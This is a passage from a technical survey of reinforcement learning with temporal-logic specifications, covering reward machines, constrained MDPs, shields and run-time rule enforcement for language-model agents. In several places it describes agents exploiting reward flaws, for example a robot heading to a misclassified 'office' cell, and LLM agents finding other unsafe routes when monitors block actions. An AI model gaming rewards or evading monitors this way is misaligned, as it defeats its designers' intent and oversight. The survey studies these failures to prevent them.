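The limit-average return avoids the problem for these simple formulas. For F goal, the machine gives a reward of 0 until the agent reaches the goal and 1 on every step afterwards. A run that reaches the goal has an average of 1, however long it takes, and any other run has an average of 0, so the expected average equals the probability of reaching the goal. For a safety formula, the machine gives 1 per step until any violation and 0 from then on.

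The same idea works for the office robot. Its automaton only moves forward, from q₀ towards q₂ or q₃, so every run eventually settles in one state. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for every step in q₂, where the coffee is delivered and the decorations are intact, the expected average reward equals the probability of satisfying the whole formula.

### Rewards from Rabin and Büchi automata

Some tasks cannot be completed in a finite number of steps. For example, the formula GF g requires g to be true infinitely often. Its Büchi automaton accepts runs that take accepting transitions infinitely often. If each accepting transition earns a reward of 1, the average reward measures how frequently these transitions occur, but the formula does not depend on that frequency. In *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018) compare two policies.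 The first always takes an accepting transition every ten steps. The second takes one at every step, but has a probability of 0.5 of never taking any. Maximising average reward favours the second policy, which averages 0.5, over the reliable one, which averages 0.1.

Deterministic Büchi automata also cannot express some LTL formulas, such as FG g, which requires g to be true forever from some point on. Deterministic Rabin automata can express every LTL formula. A Rabin automaton has one or more pairs (B, G) of sets of transitions. It accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run takes transitions in B only finitely often and transitions in G infinitely often.

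In 2014, Sadigh and colleagues proposed defining rewards directly from these pairs. Each pair has its own reward function, which gives −R₋ for transitions in B, R₊ for transitions in G, and 0 for all others. They claimed that if some policy satisfies the formula with probability 1, then there is at least one pair for which every reward-maximising policy also does so, provided the discount factor and the ratio R₋/R₊ are high enough.

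Hahn and colleagues refuted this with a grid of four cells. The agent starts in one corner. The two neighbouring cells have the labels g₀ and g₁, and the opposite corner has the label b. The agent can rest or go. If it goes, it moves to the other cell in its row with probability p and to the other cell in its column with probability 1 − p. The formula is

(FG g₀ ∨ FG g₁) ∧ G ¬b,

where ∨ means "or". The agent must settle in one of the two marked cells and never enter the forbidden one. It can do this with certainty by going once and then resting wherever it lands.

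Each Rabin pair, however, covers only one of the marked cells. An agent rewarded for settling in g₀ moves again if it lands in g₁, and may then enter the forbidden cell. The highest probability of success is 1/(2 − p) for one pair and 1/(1 + p) for the other. With p = 1/2, both are 2/3, although the agent could have succeeded every time. The shortfall arises because the designer has to choose a pair before knowing where the agent will land.

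Their repair uses limit-deterministic Büchi automata, which can express every LTL formula. Such an automaton has an initial part and a final part, and it is deterministic except for a single choice of when to move from the first to the second. The agent makes this choice as an extra action. In the grid example, it can wait until it lands in a marked cell and then commit to staying there.

The reward must also not depend on how frequently accepting transitions occur. Hahn and colleagues add a final state t, to which the agent jumps with probability 1 − ζ at every accepting transition, where ζ is slightly below 1. The aim is to maximise the probability of reaching t, without discounting. A run with infinitely many accepting transitions reaches t with probability 1, whether they occur at every step or every tenth step. A run with only k accepting transitions does not satisfy the formula, but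 it still reaches t with probability 1 − ζᵏ, which is about 0.10 for ζ = 0.99 and k = 10.

The undeserved reward disappears as ζ approaches 1. Hahn and colleagues prove that above some threshold, every policy that maximises the probability of reaching t also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula. It is enough that

(1 − ζ) · f < δ.

Here f is the largest expected number of accepting transitions before a run settles into its final pattern, and δ is the difference in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. With f = 40 and δ = 0.05, ζ has to exceed 0.99875. Both f and δ depend on the dynamics, so choosing ζ presents the same difficulty as choosing γ. However, if some policy can satisfy the formula with probability 1, every ζ between 0 and 1 works.

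Even in that case, a learner may not find the right policy. In one of their tests, an agent chose between two chains of states. The first had accepting transitions throughout but ended in a region with none, while the second had none until it ended in an accepting region. In theory, the second chain is better for any ζ. But with a low ζ, the agent was so likely to reach t on either chain that Q-learning rated them equally. The resulting policy mixed the two and satisfied the formula with probability 0.5. The agent reliably chose the second chain only as ζ approached 1.

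Bozkurt and colleagues proposed a related method that uses one discount factor at accepting states and a higher one everywhere else. Alur and colleagues point out that the method's guarantee also holds only above a bound that depends on p.

### A faithful translation to average reward

Alur and colleagues left open whether every LTL formula has a faithful translation to a reward machine with average reward. They proved one negative result, that for the formula GF b, no machine that receives only the labels works in every environment.

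The machine must give a higher average reward when b is always true than when b is never true, by at least some fixed ε. A run can make b true infinitely often, but so rarely that its average reward is within ε/2 of the average for b never being true. This run satisfies the formula. A policy that with probability slightly below 1 makes b true at every step, and otherwise never makes it true, earns a higher expected reward but satisfies the formula with lower probability.

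*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* answers yes to the open question. It first proves that the reward needs memory, using the example of a car that should visit a petrol station exactly once. The environment has two states, the road and the station. Action a keeps the car on the road, and action b takes it from the road to the station or back.

A car that fulfils the task goes to the station once, returns, and then repeats action a forever. The one trip has no effect on the long-run average reward, which is r(road, a, road). A car that never goes to the station and always takes action a has the same average. Any memoryless reward that makes the correct policy optimal therefore makes "never refuel" optimal too. This holds even if the designer knows all the transition probabilities.

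A reward machine with three states is sufficient:

| Visits so far | Reward per step |
|---|---|
| none | 0 |
| one | 1 |
| more than one | 0 |

Only a car that visits exactly once has an average reward of 1.

The general construction starts from the product of the environment and the automaton. An end component is a set of product states, together with permitted actions that let the agent stay in the set forever and reach any state in it from any other. It is accepting if visiting all of its states infinitely often satisfies the formula. With probability 1, a run that satisfies the formula ends up in an accepting end component.

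A reward of 1 for every step in an accepting end component does not ensure that the agent completes the task. Suppose the task is to visit state s₁ infinitely often, and the agent can either stay in s₀ or move between s₀ and s₁. The two states form an accepting end component, so an agent that stays in s₀ forever would receive the full reward without ever visiting s₁. To prevent this, the machine selects one action for each state of the component and stops the reward permanently if the agent takes any other. An agent that keeps to the selected actions visits every state in its component again and again.

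To build this machine, the designer has to know which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities. The full version drops this requirement by recording every transition that has occurred and computing the components from this record. If the agent deviates from the selected actions, the reward stops until a previously unseen transition occurs, because that transition may change the components.

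The machine is about as large as the automaton if the possible transitions are known. Otherwise, it needs a state for every possible record of transitions. The office grid has at most 432 product states with four actions each, so even if the agent never slips, there are up to 1,728 transitions and 2¹⁷²⁸ possible records.

This result is compatible with the negative one because the machine observes the actual states and actions as well as the labels, and the designer builds it for a particular set of states and actions. It can therefore detect when the agent is in a loop where b will recur, and it gives the full reward on every step of that loop, even if b is true only once in a million steps. Alur and colleagues had explicitly left this possibility open. Their impossibility theorem for discounted rewards also still holds, since the new translation uses average reward.

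The translation also helps agents that never find an exactly optimal policy. A policy's average reward never exceeds its probability of satisfying the formula, and the two have the same maximum. If a policy's average reward is within 0.05 of that maximum, its probability of satisfying the formula is therefore also within 0.05 of it.

### Learning in the limit

A faithful reward is of little use if no algorithm can find the policy that maximises it. The 2024 paper gives an algorithm that solves a discounted problem in each round k, with γ = 1 − 1/k. It uses a standard method that returns a policy within 1/k of the optimum, except with probability 1/k². The expected number of failed rounds is at most 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, or about 1.64, so with probability 1 the failures eventually stop. The discount factor also eventually passes the environment's threshold, which happens in round 181 in the example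 with the 20-step route.

From some round onwards, every policy the algorithm returns is optimal. Which round that is depends on the unknown dynamics, so an observer can't tell when it has been reached.

The paper claims to settle two of the four open problems that Alur and colleagues posed:

| Open problem | Answer |
|---|---|
| 1. Is there a faithful translation from LTL to reward machines with average reward? | Yes |
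| 2. Is there a faithful reduction from LTL to average or discounted reward if the designer may also modify the environment, without knowing p? | Not claimed, but for average reward it appears to follow from the first answer, since the designer may also leave the environment as it is |
| 3. Is there a reduction to discounted reward that turns near-optimal policies into near-optimal ones, if one step in the modified environment may take any number of real steps? | Not addressed |
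| 4. Can an algorithm learn optimal policies for LTL in the limit? | Yes |

### How many samples are enough

For ordinary discounted rewards, some algorithms are probably approximately correct (PAC), which is a stronger guarantee than eventual success. After a bounded number of samples, the policy's value is within ε of the optimum with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound depends on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

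Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) prove in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it has a finite horizon. A formula has a finite horizon if, for some number H, the first H labels always determine whether it is true. For example, a ∧ X a ("a is true now and at the next step") has a horizon of two steps. F goal has no finite horizon, because a run that has not reached the goal may still do so later. G ¬decoration has no finite horizon either, because an intact decoration may still break.

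The argument for F h uses two environments that look almost the same. The agent starts in state g and can take action a₁ or a₂. In one environment, a₁ leads to h with probability p, and a₂ leads to a dead end with probability p. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Otherwise, the agent stays in g.

Until the agent has left g at least once, it has no information about which environment it is in, and any choice between the actions is a guess. After N attempts, the probability that it has learned nothing is (1 − p)^N, and a guess is wrong half the time in at least one of the environments. The error can stay below δ only if ½(1 − p)^N ≤ δ, which gives

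N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p).

For δ = 0.1, this means 16 attempts if p = 0.1, about 1,600 if p = 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. Since p can be arbitrarily small, no fixed number of attempts is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to all other infinite-horizon formulas. Each of these allows some pattern, such as uneventful steps for G ¬decoration, to repeat any number of times while the outcome remains undecided. They also tested several algorithms of the time, including the one by Hahn and colleagues, and found that the algorithms needed more samples as p got smaller.

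Alur and colleagues independently proved the impossibility for safety formulas, and their explanation shows why discounted rewards are different. Suppose a robot patrols a floor forever and must never break a decoration. If its probability of breaking one is exactly 0 on each step, it satisfies the formula with certainty. If that probability is one in a million, it will eventually break one, so its probability of satisfying the formula is 0. No practical test could distinguish these two floors. But with a reward of 1 for each step before the first breakage and γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 100 on the first floor and 99.99 on the second. Small errors about the environment barely change a discounted return, which makes it learnable but also means it cannot faithfully represent a rule that has to hold forever.

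### What practitioners give up

The most common concession is to use a finite horizon. The tutorial *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) treats infinite horizons mainly as a source of fundamental limits and finite ones as the practical case. If the office robot has 200 steps to complete its task, the machine can give a reward of 1 at the end if the formula is true of those steps, and 0 otherwise. Without discounting, the expected return then equals the probability of satisfying the formula, so the translation is faithful. The PAC guarantees are also available in this setting.

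However, the 200-step specification places no restriction on what happens after step 200. The best action may also depend on the time left, so the learner has to include a step counter in its state, which turns 432 product states into as many as 86,400. Such formulas are also long in plain LTL, where "a is true for 100 steps" requires a conjunction of 100 terms, so several groups have designed more compact languages for finite tasks.

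Others keep the temporal operators but change their meaning. In 2017, Littman and colleagues proposed a discounted version of LTL that gives each operator a random time limit. For example, "eventually" might expire with probability 0.01 after every step, and the formula is true only if the agent reaches the goal before then. The safe 20-step route then satisfies "eventually goal" with probability 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818, and the risky route with probability 0.9 × 0.99 ≈ 0.891. These probabilities equal the returns in the discounting example. The risky route is now correct by definition, so the reward and the formula agree, but a designer who wanted the agent to reach the goal as reliably as possible would still want the safe route. Yang and colleagues left open which of these modified logics are PAC-learnable.

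A designer who insists on ordinary LTL can supply information about the environment instead. In the example with two actions, an agent given a lower bound of 0.001 on p can stop after 1,609 attempts with an error of at most 0.1. A 2014 algorithm by Brázdil and colleagues uses a lower bound of this kind on all transition probabilities. The guarantee does not hold if the bound is wrong. Ashok and colleagues took a different approach in 2019, for formulas that require something to happen eventually. Their algorithm runs for a set time and returns a policy with the ε it has established, but this ε can be as large as 1, which guarantees nothing.

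Finally, one can accept a guarantee that holds only in the limit, either as ζ or γ approaches 1 or as the number of rounds grows. In practice, people set the parameter to a high default value and stop training after a certain time, but no proof justifies either choice. The convergence theorem of the 2024 paper also assumes finitely many, fully observable states. This assumption does not hold for a robot that has to recognise coffee machines and decorations from camera images.

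## Constraints kept outside the reward: cost limits and shields

A designer can use the reward only for the task and impose a rule separately, either as a limit on the cost the agent may incur or as a shield that intervenes in individual actions.

### Constrained Markov decision processes

A constrained Markov decision process has a cost function as well as a reward function. For the office robot, the cost could be 1 for each broken decoration and 0 otherwise. If J_R(π) is the expected return of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

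maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is a budget that the designer sets.

Suppose the robot can take a short route with a return of 9 and a 0.2 chance of breaking a decoration, or a long route with a return of 6 and no such risk. The budget for expected damage is 0.05. If the robot takes the short route with probability p, its expected return is 6 + 3p and its expected damage is 0.2p, so p can be at most 0.25. The best policy takes the short route a quarter of the time and has an expected return of 6.75.

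The usual way to solve such problems is to put a price on cost. The Lagrangian is

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r − λc. In the example,

L = 6 + 0.05λ + p(3 − 0.2λ).

No fixed penalty λ singles out the best policy. If λ is below 15, L increases with p, so the robot always takes the short route and causes four times the permitted damage. If λ is above 15, it always takes the long route and gives up 0.75 in possible return. At exactly 15, L is 6.75 for every p, so maximizing L does not favor a quarter over any other proportion.

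*ReLOAD* (2023) calls the contrary belief the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that does not randomise, but a constrained one may require randomising. A fixed penalty works when the budget is extreme. With a budget of 0, for example, the long route is optimal and any λ above 15 produces it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018) claims that the penalised solution converges to the constrained one as λ increases. In the robot example, a high λ keeps the robot within its budget, but the return stays at 6.

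### Adjusting the penalty during training

Most algorithms learn λ along with the policy. After each round of training, they compare the measured cost Ĵ_C with the budget and update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(Ĵ_C − d)),

where η is a step size. The penalty goes up when the agent overspends and down when it underspends. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that this amounts to stochastic gradient descent on the dual function, which gives the highest value of L for each λ. In the example, the dual function has its minimum at λ = 15, where it equals 6.75.

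Suppose η = 1 and the robot finds the best policy for the current λ in every round. Starting from λ = 0, it takes the short route for about a hundred rounds, and λ rises by 0.15 each time. After that, λ hovers around 15, because one round on the short route raises it by 0.15 and three rounds on the long route lower it by 0.05 each. Over many rounds, the robot takes the short route a quarter of the time, as it should. But the policy in any single round always takes the same route, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy gets a robot that either always takes the short route or always takes the long one.

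*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* deals with this by continuing to update λ while the agent runs. *ReLOAD* and *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) instead develop algorithms whose final policy converges, not just the average over rounds.

The robot also exceeded its budget throughout the first hundred rounds. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Backward Value Functions* (2020) argues that a method should ideally satisfy the constraint throughout training, not only in the final policy.

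### An average over runs

A budget of 0.05 allows an average of 50 broken decorations in 1,000 runs, however the damage is spread. A policy that breaks nothing in 99 runs and five decorations in the hundredth therefore meets it. Under the best policy in the example, the robot takes the short route in a quarter of its runs, and each of those runs still has a 0.2 chance of damage. The policy meets the budget only because the robot takes the long route in the rest.

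*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) uses a more general constraint, E[g(G)] ≤ 0, in which the designer chooses a function g of the accumulated total G. For example, g could be 0.99 if the robot breaks more than three decorations in a run and −0.01 otherwise. The constraint then allows this to happen in at most 1% of runs. The policy may need to track the total so far, because a robot that has already broken three decorations has to be more careful than one that has broken none.

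This still describes a proportion of runs. A budget of 0 rules out damage in every run (except with probability 0), but an agent that learns by trial and error must break some decorations to learn which actions break them.

### Computing a shield

A shield can also prevent damage during training. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute one before training starts. Their example is a 100-litre water tank. When the inlet valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and 0 to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save heating energy, and nobody knows in advance how energy consumption depends on the water level.

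The computation needs two automata. The safety automaton moves to an error state if the agent breaks the rule. This works only for rules whose violation can be detected after finitely many steps, so it covers G ¬decoration but not F coffee. The second automaton is an abstract model of what can happen in the environment after each action. It has to include everything the real tank can do, but it can leave out the heater.

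The product of the two automata defines a two-player game. In each turn, the environment chooses the next observation, then the agent chooses an action. The agent wins if the play never reaches the error state. The winning region W is the set of positions from which the agent can win whatever the environment does.

An algorithm finds W by working backwards from the losing positions. A tank with 100 litres is lost. A tank with 98 litres is also lost if its valve must stay open for one more second, because 2 litres may flow in. For the same reason, a tank is lost at 96 litres with two seconds left and at 94 litres with three. The agent may therefore open the valve only at 93 litres or below.

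In position g, after observation l, the shield permits the actions

{a : δ(g, l, a) ∈ W},

where δ gives the next position. The game for the tank has 602 positions.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the abstract model covers the environment's real behaviour, the agent never breaks the rule and always has at least one permitted action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, in the sense that it forbids an action only if the action would be risky in some environment that fits both the model and the observations so far.

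The shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice, or check the agent's choice afterwards and replace it if necessary. The second method also works with a policy that is already trained.

### Probabilistic logic shields

This kind of shield treats every action as either safe or unsafe. A car with a camera may only have an estimate of how likely it is that there is an obstacle ahead. Yang, Marra and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields*, therefore reweight the policy by each action's probability of being safe:

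π⁺(a | s) = P(safe | s, a) π(a | s) / Σ P(safe | s, a′) π(a′ | s),

where the sum is over all actions a′. A program in ProbLog, a logic programming language in which facts have probabilities, computes P(safe | s, a).

In one example, a neural network estimates a 0.8 probability that an obstacle is ahead, and under the rules, accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.9. Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.28. Suppose the only other action is braking, which is always safe, and the original policy chooses each half the time. Shielding raises the probability of a safe step from 0.64 to 0.84, but the car still accelerates with probability (0.5 × 0.28) / 0.64 ≈ 0.22.

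The shielded policy is at least as safe as the original one, according to the program's estimates. If p is the estimated probability that an action is safe and E is the average over the original policy's choices, reweighting actions by p changes the policy's safety from E[p] to E[p²] / E[p], which is at least as high because E[p²] ≥ E[p]².

The original experiments used two simple games and a car-racing simulation. With noisy sensors, agents with this shield committed 51% fewer violations than unshielded agents and about 25% fewer than agents with a shield that rejects actions outright.

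### Looking more than one step ahead

The program checks only the next step, but whether a plan is safe can depend on the whole sequence. In *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning With Sequential Guarantees*, De Smet, Venturato and colleagues give the example of a game in which the player has to pick up a key, wait for two monsters near the exit to come close, and then escape through a corridor to the exit. They propose approximate inference over many steps, but had not yet tested it.

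Yang and colleagues extended their program to several steps in a version of Pacman. Violations fell, but the computation required grew rapidly.

| Steps ahead | Sensors | Size of compiled program | Evaluation time (seconds) | Normalised violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | no result |

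Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, avoid this growth by learning the long-term risk from experience. Their agent chooses between options, which are short routines such as "drive to the next intersection on the left". The safety of option o in state s satisfies

P(safe | s, o) = E[P(safe | s, a) · (β(s′) + (1 − β(s′)) · P(safe | s′, o))],

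where β(s′) is the probability that the option ends in s′. In other words, the current step has to be safe, and then either the option ends or the rest of it has to be safe too. A neural network learns these values from observed steps, and the shield reweights options as it previously reweighted actions.

On one of the two maps, the car has a 0.3 chance of repeating its previous move, whatever it chooses. The rules always count stopping as safe, but a car that tries to stop just before hitting a pedestrian will fail three times in ten, which the one-step shield does not account for. The option shield reduced violations by 75% compared with the one-step shield and by 80% compared with a Lagrangian method, while the agents still learned the task. With a network trained in advance, the reductions were 98% and 99%, but this version had a separate data-collection phase. The experiments also assumed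 correct rules, perfect sensors and ready-made options.

### Objections to shields

A shield needs a model, whereas the appeal of reinforcement learning is that it can do without one. Alshiekh and colleagues answer this objection by noting that the model can be coarse and has to cover only what matters for safety. The later methods need even less, but they provide an estimate instead of a proof. A model that leaves out something important can also do harm. In the car-racing experiments of Yang and colleagues, a rejecting shield caused 18% more violations than no shield because its sensors did not capture the car's momentum. Wrong labels from a perception network can cause similar failures.

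The agent may also come to depend on the shield. If the shield replaces an unsafe action but the learning algorithm credits the reward to the agent's original choice, the agent has no reason to stop choosing that action. Penalising the choice discourages it, but Alshiekh and colleagues note that unsafe actions may still remain in the final policy. They therefore keep the shield on permanently, and nobody can safely copy the policy to a robot without one.

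Rejecting actions can also distort learning. Many algorithms update the policy as if it had chosen every action freely, even though the shield filtered the choices, which can lead to a worse policy. Probabilistic logic shields avoid this mismatch because training adjusts the shielded policy directly. REVEL, a method from 2020, updates the shield along with the policy.

Finally, a shield can be so strict that it blocks the task. The two-player game doesn't account for probability, so a one-in-a-million chance of slipping counts as much as a 10% chance. If the only way to the office runs beside a decoration and the floor could be slippery, the office robot may never deliver coffee. A probabilistic shield can let the robot pass, but the robot will then occasionally break a decoration.

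The evidence on how often this happens is mixed. On the larger map in Ascari and colleagues' study, agents with a one-step shield had few violations but never learned to reach the goal. But unshielded agents that chose one move at a time also failed, so the shield's strictness may not have been the cause. In *Enhancing Safety and Explainability of Reinforcement Learning Agents for Environmental Monitoring Tasks*, Marzari, Trotti and colleagues gave a simulated aquatic drone a control layer that corrects any action that would take it out of a precomputed safe region. They found no loss of performance.

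| Training method | Success without layer | Success with layer | Collisions without layer | Collisions with layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety term | 84.2% | 87.0% | 11.22% | 0% |
| Fixed penalty | 89.7% | 96.7% | 0.007% | 0% |
| Lagrangian | 84.0% | 94.0% | 0.001% | 0% |

The success rates varied a lot between runs, so the first increase in particular may be due to chance. The fixed penalty's success rate was at least as high as the Lagrangian method's, so the theoretical weakness of fixed penalties need not matter much when designers want almost no violations.

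### Rules that people can edit

Requirements change after deployment. If the rule is part of the reward, the agent usually has to be trained again. Khandelwal, Yip and Sheth (2026), in *Toward Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning via Editable Specifications*, suggest storing requirements in a knowledge graph, a database of facts and relations, which the agent consults at every step. The graph G contains hard constraints, preferences, and rules about when an action applies. A function C(s, a, G) equals 1 if the constraints forbid action a in state s, and the agent chooses according to

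π̃(a | s, G) ∝ π(a | s, G) · 1[C(s, a, G) = 0].

The last factor is 1 for permitted actions and 0 for forbidden ones. If the office manager adds "do not enter the mail room during deliveries", the robot obeys from the next step without retraining. A restraining bolt also imposes a rule from outside, but it works through rewards, so the agent needs time to learn from them. Preferences, such as avoiding noise at night, are added to the reward as penalties and may still require some retraining.

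This is a position paper without experiments. The formula also lacks a safeguard that the two-player game provides. A new rule may forbid every action in some state or forbid an outcome that the robot can no longer avoid, and checking only the current step will not reveal this in advance. Khandelwal and colleagues say it is an open problem to guarantee that the permitted actions are safe without restricting the robot too much.

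### Run-time rules for language-model agents

Agents built on language models can send emails, run code and move money. Operators often restrict them with written instructions or classifiers, neither of which provides a formal guarantee. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) instead intercepts each action before the agent carries it out and checks it against explicit rules. Each rule has a trigger, conditions to check, and a response. For example, a bank transfer can trigger a rule that checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user for confirmation. A rule can also stop the agent, carry out a predefined action, or have the model reconsider. Checking a rule takes a few milliseconds.

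In tests with a simulated household robot, handwritten rules reduced the completion rate for dangerous tasks to 0% in all ten hazard categories, including breakage, where it had been 79%. The completion rate for safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The researchers wrote the rules from the hazard descriptions in the test set, so the result is weak evidence of how well such rules handle hazards that nobody anticipated. With an agent that writes code, the rules stopped 333 programs. The researchers judged 58 of these harmless and let them run.

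Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, Wang and colleagues report 95.56% as both the precision of the rules and the share of risky cases the rules stopped, but these are different measures. Some rules were too narrow, covering only the files named in the examples, and others were too broad, such as one that banned all pouring, including watering plants.

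*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses one model to write rules from policy documents and another to criticise them. The rules are in Cedar, a language for access policies, and a separate program enforces them. On a medical benchmark, the rules covered substantially more of the written policy than earlier handwritten ones. Translating English into formal languages remains difficult in general. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, 2026), a survey of the field, cites a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of translations from English into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

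Rules about single actions have the same weakness as one-step shields. An agent may be allowed to read a payroll file and to send emails, but not to email the payroll file to a stranger. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) checks whole sequences of actions against temporal formulas. It finds that results depend as much on what the log records as on what the formulas can express. If the log does not record the source of an email's contents, no formula can detect the leak. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) therefore tracks which events led to which others, including across several agents.

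Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent completes its task safely. Dantas reports that monitoring reduced unsafe actions by 65% in one study of household agents. In a study of agents that handle customer transactions, the monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. *Soteria* (2026) tries to reduce these failures by verifying a plan in advance, so that the agent has a safe way to continue when the monitor blocks an action.

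## Linking the symbols to what the neural network perceives

The theorems in the previous sections are about sequences of labels. A faithful reward, for instance, leads to a policy that maximizes the probability that the labels satisfy F(coffee ∧ F office) ∧ G ¬decoration. Coffee reaches the office with that probability only if the labels are correct. A robot with a camera gets its labels from a neural classifier, which sometimes makes mistakes.

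The automaton follows the classifier's labels. If the classifier misses a decoration, the automaton stays in q₁ while the robot tramples the decoration. The reward machine then pays for the delivery as usual, and a shield that uses the same classifier does not intervene. A proof about the formula still holds for the estimated labels, but for the true labels it gives only

P(true labels violate the formula) ≤ P(estimated labels violate it) + P(at least one label in the run is wrong).

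The last term grows quickly with the length of the run. If each step has an independent 1% chance of a wrong label, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. To keep it below 5%, the error rate per step has to be about 1 in 2,000. The bound is crude because many errors are harmless. For example, a false "coffee" changes nothing if the robot already has coffee, but a false "office" at that point ends the episode.

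Rare labels are especially unreliable. Parac and colleagues calculate this for an office grid where two of the 108 cells have a coffee machine. Their sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. If the robot is equally likely to be in any cell and the sensor reports coffee, the probability that there really is coffee is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65.

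There is only one office, so the same calculation gives 0.48, which means a report of "office" is more likely to be false than true. These probabilities change with the robot's policy, because a trained robot is not equally likely to be in every cell.

### Accuracy where the policy goes

Errors are often tied to particular places. Suppose a classifier labels 99 of 100 cells correctly but always mislabels the remaining cell as the office. The robot already has its coffee, the false office is 2 steps away, and the real one is 20 steps away. The reward machine uses the classifier's labels and gives a reward of 1 on the step after the robot arrives. With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, the discounted return is 0.95² ≈ 0.90 for going to the false office and 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36 for going to the real one.

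If a robot finds a place during training that the classifier mistakes for the office, and it maximises its return, it will go there every time and never deliver the coffee, even though the classifier's average accuracy is 99%. The designer therefore has to measure accuracy in the states that the trained policy visits, and measure it again whenever the policy changes.

Training can also lead an agent to places where its classifier is more reliable. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated robot car to touch a pillar of a named colour and then enter a portal. Their classifiers were least certain at the distance where a pillar just counts as touched. They tried three methods, two of which tracked the task poorly on random drives. Agents trained with those two still succeeded because they learned to drive closer to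 the pillar.

### Keeping a belief about the machine's state

In this framework, the agent receives the true rewards during training but never the true labels, so it has to estimate which state the reward machine is in. Li and colleagues compare three ways of doing this, with the example of a robot that must dig up gold and bring it to a depot. The robot cannot reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, so each cell has an estimated probability of containing gold.

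The naive method accepts the most likely label at each step. If a cell has an estimated 0.6 probability of containing gold, the machine moves to "gold collected" as soon as the robot digs there, even if it contains pyrite.

Independent updating instead keeps a probability b(u) for each machine state u. After each step, the new probability of state u′ is

b′(u′) = Σ b(u) · P(σ),

where the sum is over all pairs of a state u and a label σ for which δᵤ(u, σ) = u′. In the office example of Parac and colleagues, the robot starts out almost certain that it has no coffee. When the sensor reports coffee, its belief changes to 0.35 for u₀ and 0.65 for u₁.

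This formula treats every label as new, independent evidence. If a cell has a 0.3 probability of containing gold and the robot digs there k times, the robot's belief that it has gold rises to 1 − 0.7ᵏ, which is 0.51 after two attempts and 0.97 after ten. But the cell either contains gold or it doesn't, so the correct belief is 0.3 however often the robot digs.

The formula also cannot correct an earlier mistake. If the office robot has a 0.65 belief in u₁ and then finds its tray empty, the belief should return to u₀, but the machine has no transition from u₁ to u₀. Li and colleagues prove that when observations reveal only part of the environment's state, independent updating can give the wrong belief even with the best possible classifier.

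Their third method, temporal dependency modelling, trains a network to predict the machine state directly from the whole history. Such a network can learn that repeated readings of the same cell add no information. The three methods led to different behaviour in three environments:

| Method | Gold mining | Traffic light | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | digs up pyrite and takes it to the depot | reverses through the intersection, even when the light is red | enters the kitchen and does the chores |
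| Independent updating | digs in the same cell repeatedly | waits for green | wanders around outside |
| Temporal dependency modelling | digs in several cells | waits for green | enters the kitchen and does the chores |

In the traffic-light task, the agent has only a forward-facing camera, so it cannot see the light when it reverses. The light is usually red less than half the time, so the most likely label is always "no violation". In the kitchen task, each of three chores is already done with probability 1/3. If an agent stands outside the kitchen and updates its belief independently at each step, after ten steps it believes that each chore is done with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰ ≈ 0.98. Using the true rewards during training did not prevent these failures.

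Temporal dependency modelling performed nearly as well as an agent with the true labels. Agents with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, the method needs many labels. Li and colleagues trained the networks on 2,000 episodes per environment (103,000 steps for the traffic light, 3.7 million for the coloured pillars), with each step labelled with the true propositions and machine state. A simulator provides these labels automatically, but people would have to label a real robot's recordings. Each new reward machine also requires retraining, and some transitions may be too rare to learn.

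The other two methods can use a general-purpose model. On the traffic-light task, GPT-4o was given no labelled examples and was nearly as effective as the specially trained classifiers. That comparison used random drives, so it does not show how accurate the labels would be for a trained policy.

### Learning the machine from noisy labels

Parac and colleagues address a harder problem, in which the agent doesn't have the reward machine either. Their method, Prob-IRM, alternates between learning the machine and learning the policy:

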